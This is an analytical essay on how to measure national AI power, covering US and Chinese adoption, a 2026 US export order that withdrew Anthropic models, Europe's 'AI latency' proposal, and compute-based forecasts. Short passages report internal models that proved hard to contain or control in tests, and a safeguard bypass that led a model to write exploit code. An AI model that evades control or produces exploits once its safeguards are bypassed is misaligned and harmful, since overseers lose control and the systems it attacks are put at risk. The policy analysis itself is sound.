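A bigger problem for applying the argument to AI is that the gains Ding describes build up over decades, while a cyberattack or a war over Taiwan could be decided in weeks. In that time, a state with the best model in one well-prepared agency may do better than a state whose companies all use a slightly worse one. AI might also speed up its own spread by writing the software that connects it to old systems, and the leader in models could then lead in adoption too.

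### American and Chinese adoption

Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, but Wang thinks China coordinates the spread of AI better than the United States does. The data don't settle the matter. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. But the China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency, had already counted 515 million Chinese users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the whole population.

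Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low, because it relies on data from Microsoft's own products and Chinese people mostly use Chinese apps. The official count may be too high, since someone who tries a chatbot a few times can count as a user. Neither figure measures how much work people do with AI. Revenue is a better guide to that, and American companies earn far more, though some of their revenue comes from abroad and Chinese models are cheaper.

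China has the advantage in factories. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and don't need advanced AI, but adding it should be easier for companies that already run them. The Chinese government also wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027, though this target is little evidence of current use.

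Military adoption is even harder to compare. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. China's military is buying a lot of AI, but purchases don't show whether soldiers use it well, and China has fought no recent war in which outsiders could observe them using it. The United States probably leads in using AI for office work and in combat experience with it, while China may well lead in using it for manufacturing.

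### Models that stay in the laboratory

Some of the strongest models have not been deployed outside the companies that trained them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

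These models exist, but the American government has not yet fielded them. If only paperwork stands in the way, it could perhaps start using one within weeks, as the reported deployments of Mythos suggest. But more chips or a faster contract won't help if nobody can control the model, and an army that deployed it anyway might endanger itself.

A company can also benefit from a model it never releases, for example by using it to write code or design the next model. Part of the model's value would then reach the government later, through safer successors.

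Outsiders can't count unreleased models, because companies don't have to disclose how many they have or what the models can do. The usual estimates of the American lead cover only released models, so they probably understate what American laboratories have and overstate what the American government can use. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders know even less about those.

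## Europe's proposal for AI latency and the limits of the nuclear comparison

The Pentagon chose to give up Claude and had months to replace it, but Anthropic's foreign customers had no such choice or time in June 2026, when an American export order led the company to switch off its two best models worldwide within hours. A month earlier, two researchers had proposed that Europe prepare for such a loss by developing what they called AI latency, an idea copied from nuclear strategy. It means the ability to build or deploy an adequate AI system quickly after losing access to the best ones.

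### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. According to the Harvard Law Review, the order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require an export license without the usual rulemaking.

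Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models remained available.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House adviser David Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the open-weight Kimi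 K2.7. If so, the order did very little to limit access to this hacking ability.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them. The European Union waited about three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

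### Capability rented from abroad

A government that rents a foreign model has fielded capability that another state can take away. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that hosting American services in France might give Paris some leverage but could not prevent a cut-off. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these companies' contracts usually gave them no remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law.

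In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since Americans lost the models too. But European governments have to plan for what Washington can do as well as what it intended in June, and they can't predict when it will act again. *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) notes that Anthropic and the government settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what ended it. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

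The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. A court might therefore have rejected the order, but Congress could make the next one easier to defend.

The practical damage was fairly small. Customers could switch to Anthropic's previous models or to its American competitors, so they were set back by a few months of progress for less than three weeks. An order covering all American models would be far more serious, and a European fallback would have to be good enough for that case.

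### Five elements and a trigger

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that Europe doesn't need its own frontier model but should be able to produce a "good enough" one in a crisis. It uses Japan as its example from nuclear strategy.

They doubt that all of Europe would agree to such a plan, so they suggest a coalition of willing countries. To join, each country would need some open-source AI capability of its own. In France that might be the company Mistral, and in Britain an enlarged version of the AI Security Institute. The coalition would then need five things:

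1. A permanent laboratory that distills, retrains and adapts the best open-weight models. Singapore's SEA-LION program already does this with models from Meta and Alibaba.
2. Shared computing power and good specialized data, both held in Europe.
3. People who know every stage of making a model, from preparing data to putting it into service.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practice switching between suppliers.
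5. An agreement on when to activate all this.

The hardest part is agreeing in advance on what counts as a crisis. Without an agreement, governments would argue about whether they were in one while their systems were down. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest thresholds such as sudden export restrictions or disruption to AI services in critical sectors. They also want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. But Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, so an AI version would not guarantee that any country released its chips.

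The June order was plainly a sudden export restriction, so it would have met the threshold on the first day, but Washington lifted it before a new training project could have achieved anything. A coalition that waited a month to be sure would have avoided wasting its effort in June, but would lose a valuable month in a longer cut-off.

Splitting the trigger in two would solve much of this problem. Each ministry could switch to a stored open-weight model as soon as its usual model failed, since a false alarm would do little harm. Only training a new model, which is expensive, would need a joint decision.

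### Full sovereignty or adoption alone

Supporters of full sovereignty want Europe to make its own frontier models and control more of the industry that supports them. The French AI and Digital Council argues that Europe can't rely on foreign models being available when it needs them. It also warns that many developers leave France because they have few chances to work on frontier models there. This is also a problem for AI latency, since ambitious researchers may not want to spend their careers adapting other people's models.

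Ward-Jackson and McBride reject this option because they estimate that an independent European technology stack would cost $300 billion over a decade. The European Commission has since announced a larger package, in June, which aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over the next decade. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from when *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) appeared. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble", and only about 10 percent of government cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

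Actual commitments are much smaller. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centers) worth €30 billion in total. Only about €1 billion of that was firmly committed, and the chips will be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 to 5 billion.

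The French presidency announced a joint European laboratory on December 2 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It will work on frontier models with over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a billion euros would buy a data center of about 30 megawatts, less than 3 percent the size of Colossus 2.

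The opposite view is that Europe should focus on using AI. The economist Luis Garicano, as Ward-Jackson and McBride summarize him, thinks Europe can't compete at the frontier and should benefit from AI by adopting it quickly. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune that Europe should build smaller and more efficient models, and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race. Ding's history of earlier technologies gives this view some support. But a country that had only adopted AI would have nothing to fall back on if its access were cut off, and its losses would increase with how much it had adopted.

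Some researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* would secure access through contracts and trade policy instead. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, so a promise of access would have to come from Washington. Europe has leverage because American chips depend on ASML's machines. But Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Even after decades of alliance, Europe did not fully trust American assurances.

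### What smaller states can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what different kinds of independence cost:

| What the state gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model retrained for its language or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing of models and a supply of trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic data centers that run models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
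| One frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion |

Almost any European country can buy the first three and keep its services running through a cut-off, though with an older model. A state would have to keep paying for the last two, because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Even rich countries mostly buy the cheaper kinds. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI since 2024 but still depends on American chips, and had to limit its cooperation with China to get them. Japan comes closest to AI latency. It has paid for selected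 models and computers of its own as a fallback and otherwise relies on global suppliers.

### What a European surge would take

Ward-Jackson and McBride don't say how many chips or people a surge would need, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose Europe wants a new model whose final training run takes 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a short-lived American rule of January 2025 would have controlled the most advanced closed models. Experiments, failed runs and post-training might need three times as much again, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. With 100,000 of them, the work would take

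4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A cluster of that size draws 130 to 180 megawatts, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026. A surge would therefore need roughly 7 to 9 percent of that capacity. Europe has enough chips, but many of them probably serve American companies or other paying customers.

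The number of people is harder to estimate. Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for an H100, and at that price the computing would cost about $560 million. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute half to two thirds of a frontier model's development cost to hardware and a quarter to half to research staff. If the same proportions held, staff would cost $210 million to $560 million, enough to pay 210 to 560 people at an assumed $1 million each.

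The table compares this project with cheaper responses. The retraining row assumes a tenth of the final run's compute, and the staff numbers in the first two rows are guesses.

| Response | H100-equivalents | Power | People | Time until officials can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a stored open-weight model | About 1,000 | About 1 MW | Dozens | Days, if it is already installed |
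| Retrain an open-weight model | 10,000 | 13–18 MW | About 100 | 3–4 months |
| Train a new model on existing chips | 100,000 | 130–180 MW | 210–560 | 7 months |
| Train a new model in a new data center | 100,000 | About 80 MW | 210–560 | 19–27 months |

The seven months include one to free the chips from other work, four to train the model, and two to test and install it. This estimate holds only if the team and the data are ready on the first day. Recruiting several hundred specialists during a crisis could easily add another year. The last row uses the construction times of Colossus 2 and Abilene, and its newer chips need less power. It also depends on Washington still selling chips to Europe after cutting off access to American models, which seems doubtful. The chips Europe owns before a crisis are therefore worth much more to it than the ones it plans to buy.

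Training a new model is also hard to justify while good open-weight models are available. After seven months of work, the European model would have to beat whatever Europe could have downloaded on the first day. Training one would make sense mainly if new open-weight models became unavailable or governments didn't trust them, both of which are possible. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might withhold future models, and that Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese ones. They advise governments to store the weights in their own countries, since a download site can close as suddenly as a hosted service.

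### A fixed threshold and a moving one

A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, no matter how advanced a rival's bombs are. An AI model from two years ago still does what it did then, but is much less useful against a rival with a current one. A latent nuclear state can therefore keep the same goal for decades, while a latent AI state has to keep revising its goal as rivals' models improve.

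How often a fallback model needs replacing depends on its purpose. A hospital that uses AI to summarize records could manage with the same model for years. Cyber defense needs newer models because attackers keep getting better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British test in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A fallback model for defending networks might therefore be out of date soon after a government installed it.

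The threshold for nuclear weapons also moves once a state wants more than one device. For example, the force Japan would need to survive an attack depends on China's growing arsenal.

A country or continent can become more capable without catching up. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI data center capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would still be slightly above 5 percent, about the same as now. Europe would be able to train today's models much more easily, but its position relative to the United States would hardly improve.

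### Stockpiles that age

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in Japan's stockpile, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, though the stockpile does lose some quality because plutonium-241 decays much faster. A reserve of AI chips becomes outdated within a few years. World AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Europe 2031, so a cluster that never changed would lose half its share in under a year. After four years at that rate, it would have about one twenty-third of its original share. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow, but a state would still have to buy chips regularly to stay equally prepared.

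A trained model's weights are easier to keep than the knowledge of how to train it, because a file can be copied perfectly and stored for almost nothing. Japan has plenty of plutonium but nobody who has designed a warhead, and a European laboratory could be in a similar position if it stored models without regularly retraining them. The permanent laboratory that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose would guard against this.

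### Capacity with other uses

Civilian use can cover part of the cost of maintaining AI latency. Ward-Jackson and McBride stress that the chips and engineers would be useful in peacetime, since companies and ministries need people who can adapt models. Nuclear latency has some civilian value too, because enrichment plants make reactor fuel, but stored plutonium earns no revenue.

However, chips that earn money are already in use, so a European government that wanted 100,000 of them for four months would have to take them from paying customers, who would object. American carmakers resisted conversion in 1941 for similar reasons. Europe could avoid some of this resistance by paying data centers now for the right to take over part of their capacity in an emergency, much as grid operators pay large users to cut their consumption when power is short.

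### What an older model can deter

A few nuclear weapons may deter a much stronger state, because a single one can do terrible damage even if the enemy has thousands. An older AI model has no such effect. If Russia had better hacking models than Europe, it would hardly be deterred by knowing that Europe could finish a mediocre one in seven months, and it might attack sooner.

Ward-Jackson and McBride nevertheless claim that AI latency would provide deterrence as well as resilience. The deterrence claim is more plausible when the state to be deterred is an ally that might cut off access. A fallback model reduces the harm of a cut-off and therefore the pressure Washington can apply by threatening one. This works even if nobody believes Europe would ever train a new model, because the stored one is enough.

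Europe could also threaten to build its own AI industry, which would cost American companies customers. But as with Fuhrmann's condition of restraint, the threat works only if Europe would refrain from building when Washington behaves well. The new laboratory and the gigafactories suggest that Europe will try to reduce its dependence anyway, so Washington has less to gain by behaving well.

### What outsiders can see

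International inspectors count Japan's plutonium by the kilogram, but nobody has a similar count of AI chips. Europe 2031 says its list of European data centers may include some that companies never build and miss others that are not public. Estimates for individual sites can also be far off, as Epoch AI's was for Wuhu.

A rival would probably notice a large new data center in satellite images long before it opened. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, since a data center used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Someone could also send a copied model across a border without anyone outside noticing.

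A rival would have a fair chance of seeing a surge that began with a new data center, but might easily miss one that used existing chips. A state could therefore convert latent AI power into fielded power without the dangerous years that Japan would face while building a bomb. Its promises not to convert would also be hard to believe, because it has no established way to prove that it is not training a model, whereas it could invite inspectors to confirm that it is not making a bomb.

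### Whether a rival could stop it

Data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. On March 1, 2026, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but did not do so. Cheap drones can interrupt cloud services, though these attacks did not stop anyone from developing a model.

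Clancy and Naugle also list quieter methods, such as cyberattacks, interference with supplies, and propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centers and power projects. The easiest method for the United States to use against Europe would be to stop selling it chips. That would have little effect on a surge that used existing hardware, but over several years it would leave Europe with an aging reserve.

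*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centers. A government that expected this would have less reason to race. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

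The main objection is that rivals would not know when to act. In the Cold War, each side promised to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could have missed. Sabotage has to come before the other side succeeds, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm or a training run in a building that has been open for years. A government that waited for proof could be too late, but acting on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary project. Spies could provide some of the evidence, but the accused state would deny it, and other countries would have trouble judging who was right.

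Sabotage would also probably only cause a delay. Iran's enriched uranium survived the bombing of its nuclear sites. An attack on a data center would in most cases leave the researchers alive, and the model weights would survive if anyone had kept a copy elsewhere. The delay could still be worthwhile if the attacker needed only a few months to get ahead.

A European surge is an unlikely target for this kind of sabotage. It would use 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of what Colossus 2 has now, to train a model that would be behind the frontier from the start. A rival that feared being overtaken would have much more reason to watch Colossus 2 in Memphis.

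## Which layer to measure

The right measure of AI power depends on the question a government needs to answer. A European ministry that loses access to American models needs to know what it can run tomorrow, while a government worried about Colossus 2 needs to know what its rival could train over the next several years. Analysts mostly favor one of four measures: the best models, the stock of compute, the industry that supplies that compute, or how widely people use AI.

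### Models, compute, industry or adoption

The argument for measuring models is that some contests will end before either side can build anything new. A state under cyberattack has to defend itself with the models it already has. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. If AI works the same way, better models could outweigh a larger number of older ones.

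Outsiders can't always see the best models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic published on December 4 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

Compute is easier to count, and it limits both how many models a state can train and how much work it gets from them. The second limit may already be tightening, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Clancy and Naugle's first measure of national power is total compute, alongside counts of frontier models. They also divide the compute a state controls by all the compute it uses. China's ratio would be about two thirds, since 1.8 million of the roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents it uses are in China.

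Those who would measure industry reply that a stock of chips lasts only a few years, so the side that can keep replacing and expanding its stock will win a long contest. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a change in China's grid capacity or in American permitting will affect frontier models years before any benchmark shows it, and that China is gaining in the areas that are hardest to reverse. These judgments are qualitative, but the Second World War supports the general point, since American factories mattered little to the fighting in 1940 but a great deal in 1944.

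The argument for measuring adoption is that a model has no effect until people use it. JPMorganChase describes Washington as betting on frontier capability and Beijing on wide use at low cost. Ding's history of earlier technologies supports Beijing's bet, at least over decades. Wide use also produces revenue and data for the next models. But a country that has thoroughly adopted a foreign model can still lose access to it within hours, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

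### War potential and the Composite Index

Scholars had much the same argument about whether to measure armies or steel production. Klaus Knorr (1956), in *The War Potential of Nations*, divided a country's potential for war into economic capacity, which determines what it could produce; administrative competence, which determines how well officials can redirect production; and motivation, which determines how much the public will give up for the war.

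Knorr's scheme fits AI fairly well. The Pentagon's trouble connecting models to its own systems falls under administrative competence, and Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips fall under motivation. A count of power stations and data centers would miss both problems. However, administrative competence and motivation are hard to measure before a crisis, so later scholars mostly counted material resources.

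The best-known count is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). It averages a state's share of the world total in six categories:

index = (total population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military personnel + military spending) ÷ 6

Four of the index's six components mostly describe latent power, while the two military ones are closer to fielded capability. Averaging them gives a country credit both for soldiers it has now and for steel that might become tanks in three years, and the score doesn't show which it has. The index also favors countries with large populations and heavy industry. It has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s, when the American economy was still several times larger.

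### Beckley's net resources

Michael Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects that both the Composite Index and gross domestic product (GDP) measure gross resources. A populous country produces a lot, but it also has to feed, police and protect its people, and what matters is how much is left over. Nobody has good historical data on those costs, so Beckley uses output per person as a rough stand-in for efficiency:

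power = GDP × GDP per person

China and Japan before the Second World War show the difference. China's GDP in 1938 was about 1.9 times Japan's, but its output per person was only a third as high:

China ÷ Japan = 1.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0.6

Japan therefore leads by about 1.6 to 1, which fits the early course of the war much better than GDP does. Beckley also finds that his measure explains who won past wars and disputes better than the usual ones do.

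The formula does worse with Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany's economy in 1942 was about one and a half times the size of the Soviet one, and its income per person before the war had been more than twice as high. Beckley's measure therefore puts Germany ahead by more than three to one, yet the Soviet Union made more munitions that year, partly because Stalin's government could take so much from a poor population.

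The formula can also lower a country's score when the country gains useful people. Suppose 100 people produce one unit each, which gives a score of 100. Another 50 people join them and produce 0.4 units each. Total output rises to 120, but output per person falls to 0.8 and the score to 96. If the newcomers consume only half of what they make, the state has more to spend than before. Multiplying total output by output per person is a convenient approximation, and the argument about costs does not require that exact form.

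Beckley's underlying point still applies to AI, because a country's total compute is a gross figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of that supply, but they used many of their chips to recommend videos, place advertisements or, in Google's case, serve cloud customers. A government could take over some of those chips in an emergency, but the companies would lose revenue that pays for new ones.

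Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet running. If a chip takes three months to go into service, only 16 million were operating, and if it takes six months, only 12 million. An analyst who counts sales may therefore overstate usable compute by a quarter to two thirds.

### Does algorithmic progress make compute a poor measure?

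States with more chips may not get better models, though counting compute assumes they do. Kaplan said on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic clarified that this includes the training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

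A run of 10²⁶ operations is small by the standards of current data centers. Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would finish it in

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

Huawei's chips might not reach 40 percent, but even at half that rate the run would take ten weeks. A shortage of chips for the final run is therefore not what keeps China from training such models.

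Laws that use training compute to identify powerful models face the same difficulty. California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that some very capable models may now fall outside it. In June, Anthropic proposed that lawmakers cut the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level.

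Training after pre-training is part of the explanation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The test settings differed, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between the OpenAI models is probably real.

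Epoch AI tried to measure how much better methods contribute overall. It assumes that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. But Epoch could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation implies a factor of four and another a factor of 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

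On the same scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year from all sources. A state that never added a training chip but always had the latest methods would have improved by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the frontier rate. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess for the share due to algorithms, perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. On either figure, chips alone can't explain most of the recent improvement.

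### Why better algorithms still reward the state with more chips

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two states have equally good researchers but one has seven times the research compute, that state makes software progress 7^0.45, or about 2.4, times as fast. The advantage grows if AI does much of the research, because AI researchers also run on chips. If compute limited all the research labor too, the advantage would approach sevenfold. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

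Some methods also work better with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A real example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale. A state with few chips can therefore gain less from the same published method than a rival with more.

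The record of open-weight models suggests that this advantage is smaller than the formula implies. If the follower worked alone at 1/2.4 of the leader's speed, it would make five months of progress in a year and fall another seven months behind. Yet the best open-weight model was about as far behind in November 2026 as in 2024. The follower presumably picks up much of what the leader learns through publications, copying and researchers changing jobs. Alternatively, the gap may be growing among unreleased models.

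Kaplan's figures are therefore a good reason to stop judging a model by the size of its training run, but a much weaker one to stop counting a state's total compute, because that total still limits how many experiments the state can run and how much it can use finished models, however good the algorithms are.

### Matching the layer to the length of the contest

The four positions conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a contest of a different length. A power station does nothing for a state in a three-month crisis if it can't supply a working model until year four. In a ten-year contest, the same power station may matter more than any model now in service. So an analyst should count a resource only if the state can convert it before the contest ends:

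usable power = what the state has now + what it can convert in time

| Length of contest | What a state can still add | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Stored or downloaded models; chips moved from other work | Models in service, trained users and compute the state can redirect |
| Two years | New models; data centers filled with chips it can buy or already makes | Compute installed and on order, power connections and access to suppliers |
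| Ten years | Fabs, power stations and perhaps its own chipmaking tools | Chip production, construction of power supplies, engineers and adoption across the economy |

These boundaries follow from conversion times, which are usually one to three years for large data centers (four months at the fastest) and at least four or five years for advanced fabs.

Adoption is worth measuring for both short and long contests, but for different reasons. In a short contest, a state has no time to train staff or connect a model to secret networks, so it has to rely on preparation it has already done. In a long one, the slow spread of AI through ordinary companies has time to raise output.

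For a few years, a state can also give its best models more compute by diverting it from other uses. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent after five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total.

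### A worked example with Alder and Birch

Suppose two states, Alder and Birch, begin a contest. Alder has the better models and more chips, while Birch has more electricity and factories.

- Alder has 10 million H100-equivalents. A shortage of power limits it to adding 3 million a year.
- Birch has 1 million and can make half a million a year. It starts building fabs on the first day, and after six years they raise its output to 6 million a year.
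- Alder's models are nine months ahead. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 5.5 months, Alder's can handle tasks about three times as long.
- Every chip lasts five years, and the original chips retire evenly over the first five.

The example leaves out improvements in chip design. The middle row of the table shows the basic case for Birch, and the last row shows the case where Birch finishes its fabs in half the time. A chip-year is one H100-equivalent running for a year.

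| | Three months (millions of H100-equivalents) | Two years | Ten years | Total work over ten years (millions of chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10.3 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 138 |
| Birch, fabs ready after six years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 65 |
| Birch, fabs ready after three years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 145 |

After three months Alder has more than nine times as much compute as Birch, as well as better models. But much of that compute may already be in use for other work. If Alder's government can redirect only a tenth of its chips at short notice and Birch's can redirect half, Alder has about 1 million chips available and Birch has about 540,000. Alder's lead is then less than two to one, and Birch gains more from having prepared to redirect its chips than from any factory it could start building.

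After two years, Alder still has more than seven times Birch's compute. It has trained several new models and can run far more copies of them. Birch's spare electricity has contributed almost nothing because Birch has few chips to power.

Birch overtakes Alder after about eight years and three months, and after ten years it is ahead by 1.6 to 1. By then none of the chips Alder began with are still running, so the balance depends on production over the previous five years.

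Birch has more chips at year ten, but Alder has done more than twice as many chip-years of work over the decade, because Birch's fabs opened late. Birch wouldn't catch up in total work until year fifteen. If the two states are competing to discover things, such as new medicines or weapon designs, total work probably matters more than who has the most chips at year ten.

If Birch halves its conversion time and opens its fabs after three years, the two-year result doesn't change, because the fabs still open too late. The ten-year result changes a lot, because Birch overtakes Alder after five years and three months and does slightly more work over the decade. A three-year error in estimating how fast Birch can build fabs would therefore be a serious problem when planning for a long rivalry, but not for a short war.

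**Copying Alder's models.** Suppose instead that Birch gets a copy of Alder's best model on the first day. Alder loses its lead in quality, which could matter a lot in a three-month contest if Birch can deploy the copy quickly. But Birch still has only about a ninth of Alder's compute to run it on. Copying is more valuable to Birch after ten years, when it can run Alder's models on more chips than Alder has. But by then it should also have enough compute to train good models of its own.

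The basic case treats Alder's power shortage as permanent, but a decade is long enough to build new transmission lines. A fair ten-year comparison has to give both states time to fix their bottlenecks. If Alder doubles its yearly additions from year six, it has 27 million H100-equivalents at year ten and stays ahead of Birch. Birch draws level in year eleven but never overtakes.

### When nobody knows how long it will last

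This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how long a contest will last. Harrison could divide the Second World War into two periods only because he knew how it ended. In 1940, an analyst certain of a short war would have ignored American factories, while one certain of a long war might have worried too little about France.

The rivals also partly control how long the contest lasts. Alder would want to settle it before losing its advantage, while Birch would want to wait. If Alder expects to fall behind in year eight, it has a reason to start a crisis in year six or seven, or to sabotage the fabs before they open. The forecast that Birch will win a long contest could therefore make a short one more likely, much as a Japanese nuclear weapons program might provoke an attack before the first bomb was ready.

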